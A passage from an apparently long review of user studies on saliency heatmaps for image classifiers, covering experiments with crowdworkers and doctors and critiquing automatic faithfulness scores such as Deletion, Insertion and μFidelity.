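The experimenters hid the names of the classes so that people couldn't answer from their own knowledge. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, covering Grad-CAM and three networks with explanations built into their design. In some of the studies, participants also had to pick the class that the network itself had chosen. The results for Grad-CAM were as follows:

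| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's choice out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already thinks. With the bird images, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. With ImageNet, they believed right predictions about 16 points more often than wrong ones. That difference is probably too large to be chance, so the heatmaps seem to have helped people recognize some wrong predictions.

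The agreement task has no group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for an answer. That makes sense, but it means the task can't show that heatmaps caused the belief. People may accept most predictions from any computer. Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence of over-reliance because they measured how often people accepted wrong labels when shown no heatmap.

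The distinction task is more informative, particularly its results for misclassified birds. People could often tell which species the network had predicted, but they picked the correct one at a rate close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the network was right, people could pick the correct species just by following its prediction. The heatmaps apparently helped people somewhat in identifying the network's prediction, but hardly at all in judging whether it was correct.

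Only someone who knows birds can tell that a highlighted wing belongs to another species, so the result might differ with ornithologists. Kim and colleagues say an ideal test would use domain experts in a real application.

Despite these results, participants liked having explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

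Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people don't agree on what each point of a scale means. Their other objections concern two of the built-in designs, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are patches stored from training photographs. They argue that HIVE assumes each prototype makes sense to people, hides the scores for how strongly it matched, and marks it with a rectangle that may include much more than the network used.

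Little of this affects Grad-CAM, which has no prototypes or rectangles. The objection to ratings does apply to the agreement task, where "fairly confident" may mean different things to different people, but not to the distinction task, where participants choose one of four options and are either right or wrong.

### Guessing a person's age

In the experiments described so far, participants could only accept, reject or choose. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk for a numerical answer, the age of a person in a photograph of their face. The experiment included all four of the necessary comparisons.

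The researchers chose the images so that the model was more accurate than earlier human guesses on half the photographs and less accurate on the other half. A person who knew when to trust the model could therefore have beaten it easily.

Chu and colleagues made the maps with Integrated Gradients and varied their quality while keeping the predictions the same. One group saw maps for the model that had made the predictions, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Another saw maps for a second, faulty model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter the older the person was. Those maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

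| Condition | Average error in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Model alone | 8.5 | 8.3 to 8.7 |
| Person with prediction | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Person with prediction and good map | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Person with prediction and faulty model's map | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Person with prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's error by more than a year and a half. Adding a map made no significant difference, whatever its quality. People with a prediction did about as well as the model alone, so they rarely corrected it on the photographs where they could have. When the model was inaccurate and people would have guessed well without it, the prediction made their guesses worse.

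With about 830 guesses per condition, the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. It could easily have missed a benefit of 0.4 years, the observed gap between the good map and no map. Two much simpler changes, introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat and showing a range of ages instead of a single number, each also gave an average error of 8.0 years. Even if the small gain is real, it may have nothing to do with what the map showed about the model.

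In the survey afterwards, participants said they had looked at the highlighted wrinkles, but doing so didn't improve their guesses. Knowing which parts of the image influenced the model was not enough to help them, as was perhaps also the case with the foxes.

Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction. The random maps did not increase this distance significantly. Some participants noticed that the highlighted places made no sense, but one of them still followed the predictions because the ages sounded mostly correct. On average, people rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the good maps.

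Ignoring the bad maps was the right decision here, because the predictions were fairly good and the maps didn't explain them. But the participants couldn't know that, and in practice a map that highlights the wall behind a person is a strong warning. People may sometimes heed such a warning, since the intervals for trust include a loss of up to 1.48 years with random maps, which would be a sizeable effect.

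### Reading photographs of the retina

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in 1,796 photographs of the retina from 1,612 people with diabetes. The scale had five levels, from none to the most severe form. The doctors worked without help, with the model's score for every grade, or with those scores and a heatmap.

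| | Moderate or worse disease detected | Eyes without it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The grades account for nearly all of the improvement. At these rates, in a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease, doctors would detect about 79 cases without help, 88 with grades, and 89 with grades and a heatmap. False alarms would rise from 31 to 35 and then to about 41. With the heatmap added, doctors would find one more patient but raise five or six more false alarms, though both differences are within the margin of error.

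Across all five levels, grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate for patients who had the disease (P < 0.001) and less accurate for patients who didn't (P = 0.006). A healthy eye has the lowest grade on the scale, so a doctor can only misgrade it by diagnosing disease that isn't there. The P-values appear to compare this condition with unaided grading, so the grades may have contributed to the drop in accuracy for patients without the disease. But with grades alone, the doctors' overall accuracy improved significantly.

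One possible reason is that programs often scale a heatmap's colours to the highest values in each image, so the heatmap of a healthy retina can have bright spots too. A doctor who looks closely at a bright spot may find a speck there and take it for a lesion. If so, a fixed scale that leaves the map dark when the evidence is weak might prevent some false diagnoses.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), a Google post by two of the study's researchers, describes individual cases. In one case, two of the three ophthalmologists who worked unaided saw no disease in an eye that had moderate retinopathy. All three who saw the model's scores graded it correctly, although the model's highest score was for "no disease". The score for moderate disease may have been enough to make them look again. A heatmap would have to help more than these scores,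 which take only a glance to read. The post mentions the heatmaps and the gain in accuracy but not the loss of accuracy for healthy eyes.

### A model with the map built in

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a newer comparison on the same disease in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*. Their network scores many small, overlapping patches of the retina separately and averages the results. The patch scores form a map that is part of the calculation, so it doesn't depend on an attribution method. Ophthalmologists had marked lesions in 94% of the regions that the map marked most strongly, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation on a standard network.

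Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the paper, decided whether an eye had any retinopathy. In each condition they read 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model classified 75% of them correctly. In the last condition, up to 12 boxes marked the regions with the strongest evidence of disease.

| | No help | Output and confidence | Output, confidence and boxes |
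|---|---|---|---|
| All eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Again, most of the gain came from the model's output, which made the doctors about as accurate as the model. The boxes added ten correct answers out of 360, mostly in cases of mild disease, where the signs are small and pointing to them should help most. But even in those cases, the boxes did not significantly improve on the output alone (p = 0.13). The paper correctly says that only support with explanations significantly improved the detection of mild disease, but it is comparing each kind of support with no help.

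On healthy eyes, the doctors gave three fewer correct answers out of 120 with boxes than without. This difference is not evidence of the harm that Sayres and colleagues found, but the experiment is too small to rule that harm out.

Djoumessi and colleagues also report that the boxes improved accuracy when the model was right (p < 0.0001) and had no detectable effect when it was wrong. The first result is hard to reconcile with their totals. If the boxes made almost no difference on the misclassified photographs, they added only about ten correct answers to the 270 given on the correctly classified ones, far too few for such a small p-value.

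The clearest effect of the boxes was to save the doctors about four seconds per photograph. Practice may explain some of this if they went through the conditions in the listed order, since the doctors in the 2019 study also got faster over time. But the doctors here were no faster with the output alone than without help, which suggests that practice wasn't the main reason. The exact size of the saving is uncertain because three of the doctors knew the study's purpose, and the analysis treats all 360 readings in a condition as independent although they came from six people.

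Saving time without losing accuracy would be very useful in mass screening, where most eyes are healthy. But in this experiment two thirds of the eyes were diseased, and the model was wrong about a quarter of them. A trial in an ordinary clinic could show whether doctors still check the rest of the retina after the boxes have been right hundreds of times in a row.

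## What changes the result across 68 user studies

Heatmaps helped people spot a classifier's reliance on snow, did not help in a task with two kinds of fox, and in one case made people more willing to accept wrong labels for dogs. Müller collected 68 user studies to look for a pattern in such results. She searched four databases in February 2024 and followed citations. A study qualified if it used a real attribution method on a real deep network, showed people images and measured how well they performed a task. She excluded studies that used text or video, collected only ratings, or had no comparison condition. She set no minimum for sample size or statistical quality because she wanted to cover as many kinds of task, image and participant as possible.

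### Counting outcomes

Müller counted how many studies reported each kind of outcome, rather than averaging their effect sizes as a meta-analysis would. She warns that such counts don't show how large or consistent an effect was. Averages would have been hard to compute, since only 52.9% of the studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

Of the 47 studies that she counts as having a baseline without explanations, 55.3% reported a benefit from maps, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% a negative effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. She counts the retina study by Sayres and colleagues three times, for a benefit with diseased eyes, a negative effect with healthy ones and no effect on overall accuracy.

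Her appendix marks the outcomes of each study, which makes it possible to separate the mixed results from the uniform ones:

| Outcomes reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Benefit only | 9 |
| Null effect only | 12 |
| Cost only | 1 |
| More than one kind | 25 |

The appendix lists outcomes for 49 studies, while the text covers 47. The table omits two studies of professional developers by Sun and colleagues because leaving them out reproduces the published percentages exactly.

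The fox scenario in the CRAFT paper by Fel and colleagues is the only study with a cost and no benefit or null effect. The paper copied its heatmap accuracies from the 2022 experiment by Colin and colleagues, whose fox scenario is listed in the appendix as a null effect, so the same people's answers count once as a null effect and once as a cost. The husky and leaf scenarios also count twice. Removing the three duplicates barely changes the percentages (55% benefit, 75% null, 30% cost), but the fox scenario shows how much a label like "cost" depends on who interprets the results.

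A more serious weakness of counting is that a small study, such as the fox scenario, can easily miss a real gain and report a null effect, while a study that tests six methods on two measures has a dozen chances to report a benefit. So the 70.2% doesn't measure how often maps are useless.

### Task type and model correctness

The appendix also shows that studies reported benefits more often with AI-focused tasks. Among studies with a baseline, 19 of the 30 with an AI-focused task reported a benefit, compared with five of the 15 with an image-focused task. Negative effects were about equally common, at nine of 30 and five of 15. The remaining two studies used both kinds of task.

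Of the five image-focused benefits, two come from experiments that taught people to tell species apart, one from the retina study, and one from a comparison with randomly chosen image regions. In the fifth, one attribution method helped experienced chess players choose their moves, while two others made their choices worse by highlighting too few or too many positions.

Müller found that the effect of maps also depends on whether the model is right, and that the direction reverses between the two kinds of task:

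| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused task | Usually no benefit, sometimes harm | Often a benefit |
| Image-focused task | Benefits in some studies | Usually no benefit, with a risk of over-reliance |

For AI-focused tasks, she takes her explanation from Yang and colleagues (2021), who argue that people expect an image to be easy for a model if it is easy for them. A map that highlights the wrong part of a simple photograph corrects this expectation. In an image-focused task, a map draws the viewer's attention to evidence, which helps only if the model has found the right evidence.

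The top row could also arise if maps make people more suspicious of the model without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose that people without maps say the model is right about 80% of all images, and that they can't tell when it is wrong. They will judge 80% of the right answers correctly and 20% of the wrong ones. If maps lower the share of images they accept to 60%, the figures become 60% and 40%, so people do better when the model is wrong but worse when it is right. A shift towards accepting more outputs would produce the bottom row. To rule this out, a study has to show that the gain on one kind of output exceeds the loss on the other.

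The foxes and the mislabelled images in Shen and Huang's experiments are exceptions to the top row, because the classifiers were wrong and the maps still didn't help. Müller thinks this is because maps reveal errors caused by the model using the wrong part of the image, but not errors caused by two classes looking alike. Shen and Huang's background errors don't fit this account. Developers in one interview study also found maps useful when the model was right, because a correct answer can hide a fault, such as when a model labels a wolf correctly only because it detects snow.

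There is less evidence for the table's bottom row than there appears to be. Of the studies that Müller cites for benefits with a correct model, only the retina study compared correct and incorrect outputs in an image-focused task. The two teaching experiments measured what students had learned, not how they dealt with good and bad advice. The others are the leaf scenarios of Colin and colleagues and of Fel and colleagues. These use the same heatmap data, and Müller classifies them as AI-focused elsewhere in the review. Djoumessi and colleagues have since reported the same pattern in a second retina experiment, though their figures are hard to reconcile.

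Müller concludes more broadly that maps help when knowing where the model looks is enough to solve the task. She sorted the studies by what participants had to work out, such as finding a bias or understanding an error, rather than by the instructions they received. This could explain why results differed across the three scenarios in the 2022 experiment even though the instructions were the same. But she drew her categories from the same studies and outcomes they are supposed to explain, so the good fit isn't an independent test.

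The boundaries between categories are also uncertain. The review's only author classifies her own experiment, in which people decided whether a word matched part of a photograph, as image-focused. She classifies an experiment in which people accepted or rejected a model's label as AI-focused, although she calls the two structurally identical. She mentions no second person who coded the studies.

Better support comes from research that she had to exclude. In visual inspection tasks such as airport baggage screening, where the difficulty is finding something, correct highlights have consistently improved people's performance. In her own quality-control experiment with simulated highlights, misplaced highlights made people worse at finding faults than no highlights. In the reviewed studies, by contrast, even badly distorted maps usually made little difference, as when people guessed ages from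 faces. A map that misplaces the wrinkles can't do much harm if knowing where they are doesn't help anyone guess an age.

### Choice of comparison

Whether a map counts as useful depends heavily on what it has to beat:

| Comparison | Usual result for maps | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing or random regions | Often better, though not in every condition | The map carries some usable information |
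| Control map | Better for predicting a classifier, no better for judging labels | Information about the model helps |
| Output, with or without confidence | Mixed | The map adds something to the output |
| Other or extended explanations | Worse in 19 of 25 studies | The map is the better explanation |
| Model alone | No better, or mixed | The person adds something to the model |

The first comparison, with chance, is so easy to beat that it inflates the count of benefits. It accounts for at least five of the 26 benefits in Müller's count. Four are from HIVE, where participants judged one prediction at a time in two studies and chose among four unnamed classes in the other two. The fifth is the comparison with random regions. Without these five studies, the share that reported a benefit falls from 55% to 50%.

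A more common mistake is to compare people who have a model and a map with people who have neither. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2022) gave seven doctors X-rays of the spine to check for fractures. The doctors were significantly more accurate with the model and its maps, although they did not rate the maps as significantly useful. Müller excluded this study because the gain could have come from the model's answer alone. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis that she did include, maps alone did not make radiologists more accurate. Maps shown with predictions and confidence scores did, but that gain could also have come from the predictions and scores alone.

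The poor results of plain heatmaps against other explanations should also be discounted somewhat. About half of the publications introduced a new technique and added a user study to test it, and researchers tend to pick tasks that suit their own method. Plain heatmaps might do better in a neutral comparison.

Even a good explanation can show no benefit over a fair baseline if it adds little to what people can already work out. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people classified text with a model's help. It estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do using people's unaided answers alone, and using those answers plus the explanation. The two estimates were nearly the same for judging whether a text was positive or negative, so the small effect on participants was unsurprising. For detecting deceptive texts, all three explanations improved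 people's decisions. The paper recommends first testing a group without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what this group lacks. Neither experiment used images, but the same check would suit heatmaps well, since a heatmap can't raise accuracy if everyone already recognises the object in the photograph.

### How the map is drawn and who reads it

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how much the drawing style of a saliency map affects people's judgment of it. They drew Grad-CAM maps as masks that show only the pixels above a threshold, as contour lines, and as heatmaps. Each of the 90 participants saw only one style. In each of 60 trials, the participant saw nine versions of one map with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and picked every version that captured the object well.

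The researchers chose imperfect maps because people can judge a perfect one without help. They measured how well a map fit the object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. When this ratio rose by 0.1, participants accepted about 0.8 more of the nine versions with heatmaps or contours, but only 0.4 more with masks. Apparently people use the colours to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask doesn't let them do.

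Participants also accepted more of the maps that covered too much (3.6 of the nine versions) than of those that covered too little (2.4 of the nine). This may partly explain why broad blobs over a dog or a bird seem convincing even when they don't show what distinguishes the breed or species. But Zhao and colleagues measured only whether a map seemed to fit the object. A faithful map of the snow detector would have failed their test, and a map that people accept more readily won't necessarily help them with a task.

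Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, did measure performance. They showed doctors 18 X-ray images of vertebrae and varied the network layer that the maps came from and the maps' colour scheme. Lower layers give smaller, more focused highlights. The colour scheme was either the traditional one or one that also showed whether the model had detected a fracture.

Focused maps were associated with more accurate diagnoses, particularly among experienced doctors. Fractures are small, so this fits the suggestion by Colin and colleagues that a map's resolution should suit the feature. The traditional colours also did better, even though the new scheme's colours carried extra meaning. It is unclear which doctors they helped, because Famiglini and colleagues report the advantage across all groups, while Müller attributes it only to the less experienced radiologists. She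 lists no baseline without maps for this study, so it provides evidence about which maps are better but not about whether doctors need them.

It is also the only study in the review that examined expertise in the subject of the images. Few studies have examined expertise in AI either. In one study of finding bugs, AI experts relied on maps more than people with less experience did. But in the yes-or-no experiments by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, experts seemed to benefit no more than lay people.

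Readers can also take more from an explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people four kinds of explanation for simple models that did not use images. People understood lists of feature importance more easily than counterfactual explanations, but they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them, and those who did were overconfident. A heatmap shows feature importance as a picture, so it may well carry the same risk.

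### Broader and newer reviews

Two earlier reviews covered explanations of every kind. Müller reports that a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people made better decisions with AI that gave explanations than without AI, but no better than with AI that gave none. Fok and Weld (2023) concluded that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the model's answer. Each review included only two or three studies of image classification.

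Their conclusions agree with the weak results for image-focused tasks, since a heatmap over a bird's wing doesn't let a lay person check whether the bird is a cardinal. They are also compatible with the benefits in AI-focused tasks. A person looking for a bias wants to know which parts of the image the model relies on, and a faithful map shows them.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They report that attribution maps are more often linked to better impressions among clinicians, but their effect on decisions is less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts were linked to improvements in both. Unlike Müller, they accepted studies that collected only opinions. They planned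 only descriptive statistics, so their review doesn't give an average effect of maps on accuracy either.

Their review does fill part of a gap, since Müller's evidence comes mostly from lay people. Famiglini and colleagues rank evidence about explanations on ten levels, with reviews of experiments on real practitioners at the top and single experiments with other participants on simulated cases at the sixth level. But studies with practitioners are often very small. Ud Din and colleagues assign a high risk of bias to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, however good its design. By that rule, the experiments with seven doctors reading spinal X-rays and six ophthalmologists reading retinas are both at high risk, and the 2019 study with ten ophthalmologists is at moderate risk at best. In breast imaging, where many researchers publish heatmaps, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*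 (2026) found only 14 eligible studies and reports that tests with human readers remain uncommon.

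## Why automatic scores and ratings can miss usefulness

Experiments with people take time and money, and most compare only a few methods. Researchers with a new attribution method therefore usually report an automatic score or ask people whether the maps make sense. Either would be a good substitute for an experiment if it predicted how well people perform with the maps. Several experiments have tested this, with mostly discouraging results, though the evidence is weaker than some of the papers suggest.

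### Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity

The most common faithfulness score is called Deletion. A program removes an image's pixels in order, from most to least important according to the map, and records the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly.

Suppose a photograph has only four pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 show snow, and pixels 3 and 4 show a husky. A "snow map" ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, and a "husky map" ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2. The score for "wolf" might then fall like this:

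| Pixels removed | Snow map's order | Husky map's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion is the area under this curve. With *n* pixels and a class score of *s*ₖ after *k* removals, it is

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_0 + s_n}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k\right)$$

The area is (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 ≈ 0.31 for the snow map and (0.45 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 ≈ 0.51 for the husky map. A smaller area is better, so the snow map counts as more faithful, and this calculation doesn't require anyone to look at either map.

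The area also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. If every score in the table were a third as high, the husky map would get 0.17, which looks better than the snow map's 0.31. This doesn't matter when comparing methods on the same images and classifier, but it makes comparisons between classifiers unreliable.

Insertion reverses the Deletion procedure. A program starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, most important first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. The two metrics can disagree about the same map. Suppose the snow on either side of a photograph is enough by itself to produce the full "wolf" score. A map that ranks one side first then starts very well on Insertion, because restoring that side brings the score to its maximum, but badly on Deletion, because removing that side changes nothing.

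Both scores use only the order of the pixels. μFidelity, which Colin and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Bhatt, Weller and Moura, also uses the map's values. A program picks many random sets of pixels, removes one set at a time, and correlates the drop in the class score with the sum of the map's values over that set:

$$\mu F = \mathrm{corr}_R\left(\sum_{i \in R} A_i,\; S(x) - S(x \text{ without } R)\right)$$

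Here *A*ᵢ is the map's value for pixel *i*, and *R* is a random set of pixels. If the snow map gives its four pixels the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the snow adds up to 0.7 and the husky to 0.3. These sums match the drops in the class score, which falls by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when the snow is removed and by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 when the husky is removed. The husky map assigns the same four values in a different order, so its sums are 0.3 for the snow and 0.7 for the husky, the reverse of the drops.

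### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A program that removes a pixel from an image has to replace it with something, often black. As with Occlusion, the class score may then fall just because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Scattered black pixels may be more unusual than one black patch. This could favour plain gradient, whose top-ranked pixels are scattered, over Grad-CAM, whose top-ranked pixels form a single patch.

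Colin and colleagues also mention the criticism that a score favours methods that internally use the same replacement for pixels as the score does. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both compared the image with zero in their experiment, so a Deletion score that sets pixels to zero would partly repeat the comparison these methods already make. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* tried blur, random noise and several other replacements, which is sensible because if a method does well with only one of them, its lead may come from the replacement.

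ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images and trains a new classifier on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. It then measures how much accuracy has dropped. A large drop means that the map had found informative pixels. ROAR requires a new training run for each combination of method and share of pixels removed.

Retraining can also make the score misleading, because the new classifier may not work like the old one. If the original classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies and the program removes the snow from every photograph, a new classifier can learn to use the animals' faces and stay accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that was entirely faithful to the original classifier. A later method, ROAD, avoids retraining by filling each gap with a slightly noisy average of the surrounding pixels. None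 of the comparisons between automatic scores and people's performance described below tested ROAR or ROAD.

### Overlap with human annotations

Other scores compare a map with a box a person drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues computed three of these scores for their 2021 experiment, in which people accepted or rejected a classifier's labels.

In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box drawn around the object. Zhao and colleagues measured how well a map fits an object with intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map's bright region and the object's box, divided by the total area they cover. If the bright region covers 40 squares of a grid, the box covers 60 and they share 30, the total area is 70 squares and the result is 30/70, or 0.43. Weakly supervised localisation draws a second box around the highlighted region and counts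 the map as correct if the intersection over union of the two boxes is above 0.5.

All three scores are based on the assumption that a classifier relies on the object it names, so the snow map would score poorly on them. The experiment's control map, which highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture, would probably score very well.

### The scores compared with people's performance

Colin and colleagues plotted Deletion against Utility, their measure of how much maps improve people's predictions, for six methods in three scenarios. They describe the relation as weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods with the best Deletion scores were the least useful in the husky and leaf scenarios. Insertion and μFidelity predicted Utility no better. The paper plots these relations but doesn't report coefficients.

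They go further and write that too much attention to faithfulness seems to reduce usefulness. The plots can't support this, because nobody improved a method's Deletion score and then found that people did worse with it.

In 2019, Biessmann and Refiano made a more direct comparison by giving the model the same task as the people. They measured the emotion-recognition model's accuracy on the masked faces. This score ranked the three attribution methods inconsistently and did not reflect how useful the maps were to people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, their 2021 follow-up, states in its full title that measures with and without people "are not correlated".

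The 2019 result may be largely due to the model, which classified only about 59% of the unmasked faces correctly. Accuracy that close to guessing can't fall much when pixels are masked, so it was unlikely to give a reliable ranking. The same score might work better with a model that recognises the expressions more accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues compared images instead of methods. For 150 correctly classified photographs from each of their two collections, they correlated each map's overlap score with people's accuracy on that photograph:

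| Maps | Intersection over union | Pointing Game | Weakly supervised localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM, dogs; Extremal Perturbation, both collections | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

With 150 images, a correlation above about 0.16 is significant, so two of the three values for Grad-CAM on ImageNet probably reflect a real relation. The relation is weak, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map. If people's true accuracy averaged 80% and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, measuring it with two answers per photograph would shrink a true correlation of 0.35 to about 0.22.

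Another limitation, which more answers would not fix, is that every label in this comparison was correct, so people were counted as accurate whenever they accepted one. A map that closely overlaps the object may make a correct label more convincing, but it could do the same for a wrong label, and these correlations would not reveal that harm. For the dog images, overlap with a box would be uninformative anyway, because the box surrounds the whole animal whatever its breed.

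### Three methods, three verdicts

Kares and colleagues compared ratings, performance and computed scores in one experiment. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology and showed each one maps from only one method. The classifier was a ResNet50, and the photographs came from 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with maps and estimated what percentage of that class the classifier gets right. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

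The table gives some of the results. Satisfaction and trust are on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error when estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
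| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The ratings of Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of the classifier's accuracy than the other two methods, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed scores. Kares and colleagues had registered the prediction that it would also do best on ratings and performance, because they thought people prefer edges to surfaces.

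Guided backpropagation scored best on Deletion and worst on Insertion, though both are meant to measure faithfulness. Earlier benchmarks had put Grad-CAM ahead on computed scores, and Kares and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of scores and data. Guided backpropagation, which came out ahead here, also fails an automatic test that Grad-CAM passes, in which the weights in a network's upper layers are randomized. The choice of automatic test can therefore change which method looks best, even before considering whether any of these tests matters to people.

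Grad-CAM's performance advantage is small, at two or three percentage points on either task. The experiment had no group without maps, so it shows which maps people used best but not whether any of them helped.

Kares and colleagues also tested, within each method, whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. Twelve of the 21 relations were significant, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. Better Deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better Insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME.

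Two of the seven unexpected results may come from reading the sparseness scale backwards. Kares and colleagues treat low sparseness as a sign of a concise map, so they count Grad-CAM's broad blobs (0.43) as more concise than guided backpropagation's thin outlines (0.81). But the package they used normally computes sparseness as a Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the importance. Their other measure of conciseness, based on entropy, also ranks guided backpropagation first. If the scale was reversed, there were seven expected results and five unexpected ones.

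The remaining pattern is still hard to trust because each relation rests on only 12 classes, and the analysis allows for differences between people but not between classes. Suppose people misjudge the classifier on one class for some unrelated reason, and the maps for that class happen to have a poor score. The analysis then counts about 50 people's misjudgements as about 50 separate pieces of evidence about the score. If each of the 12 classes counted only once, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.58 to be significant.

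The share of the map inside the object's box was most consistently related to performance, and Kares and colleagues suggest it might be the most useful proxy. When this share was 0.1 higher, people's estimates were 1.4 points closer with Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer with guided backpropagation. But object size might explain this relation, because a bigger box captures more of any map and a classifier may be easier to judge on big objects.

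### What a viewer needs and a score leaves out

Deletion gives the same score to any two maps that rank the pixels in the same order, such as one with the values 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 and another with 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. A viewer would see a clear bright spot in the first and an almost even grey in the second. The colour scheme, threshold and amount of blur also affect what people can read from a map, but most of these choices don't change the score.

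Some tasks, perhaps including the fox task, need information that no heatmap contains. A heatmap that highlighted exactly the foxes' ears might get an excellent Deletion score, but it would not show which ear shape goes with which answer.

In image tasks, the faithfulness that gives a map a good score can also make it less helpful, because when the classifier is wrong, a faithful map highlights whatever caused the error.

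### How much six methods can show

Faithfulness still matters. The test images in the 2022 experiment had no maps, so the maps could help only through what people had learned from them about the classifier. If the highlighted pixels have nothing to do with the classifier's outputs, any gain would be luck. Faithfulness may therefore be necessary for this kind of usefulness but not sufficient, in which case a faithfulness score could reliably screen out bad methods and still fail to rank the good ones.

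The comparison by Colin and colleagues is poorly suited to detecting this, because all six methods are established ones that use information from the classifier. Adding the control maps to the plots would be a simple improvement. If the control maps got much worse Deletion scores than the six methods, the score would usefully separate the two groups, even if it did not correlate with usefulness to people among the six.

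Six methods is also a very small sample, in which a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if a score were quite a good guide to Utility, with a true correlation of 0.6, an experiment of this size would detect it less than a third of the time. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.81 to 0.81. Biessmann and Refiano compared three methods, for which the threshold is 0.997.

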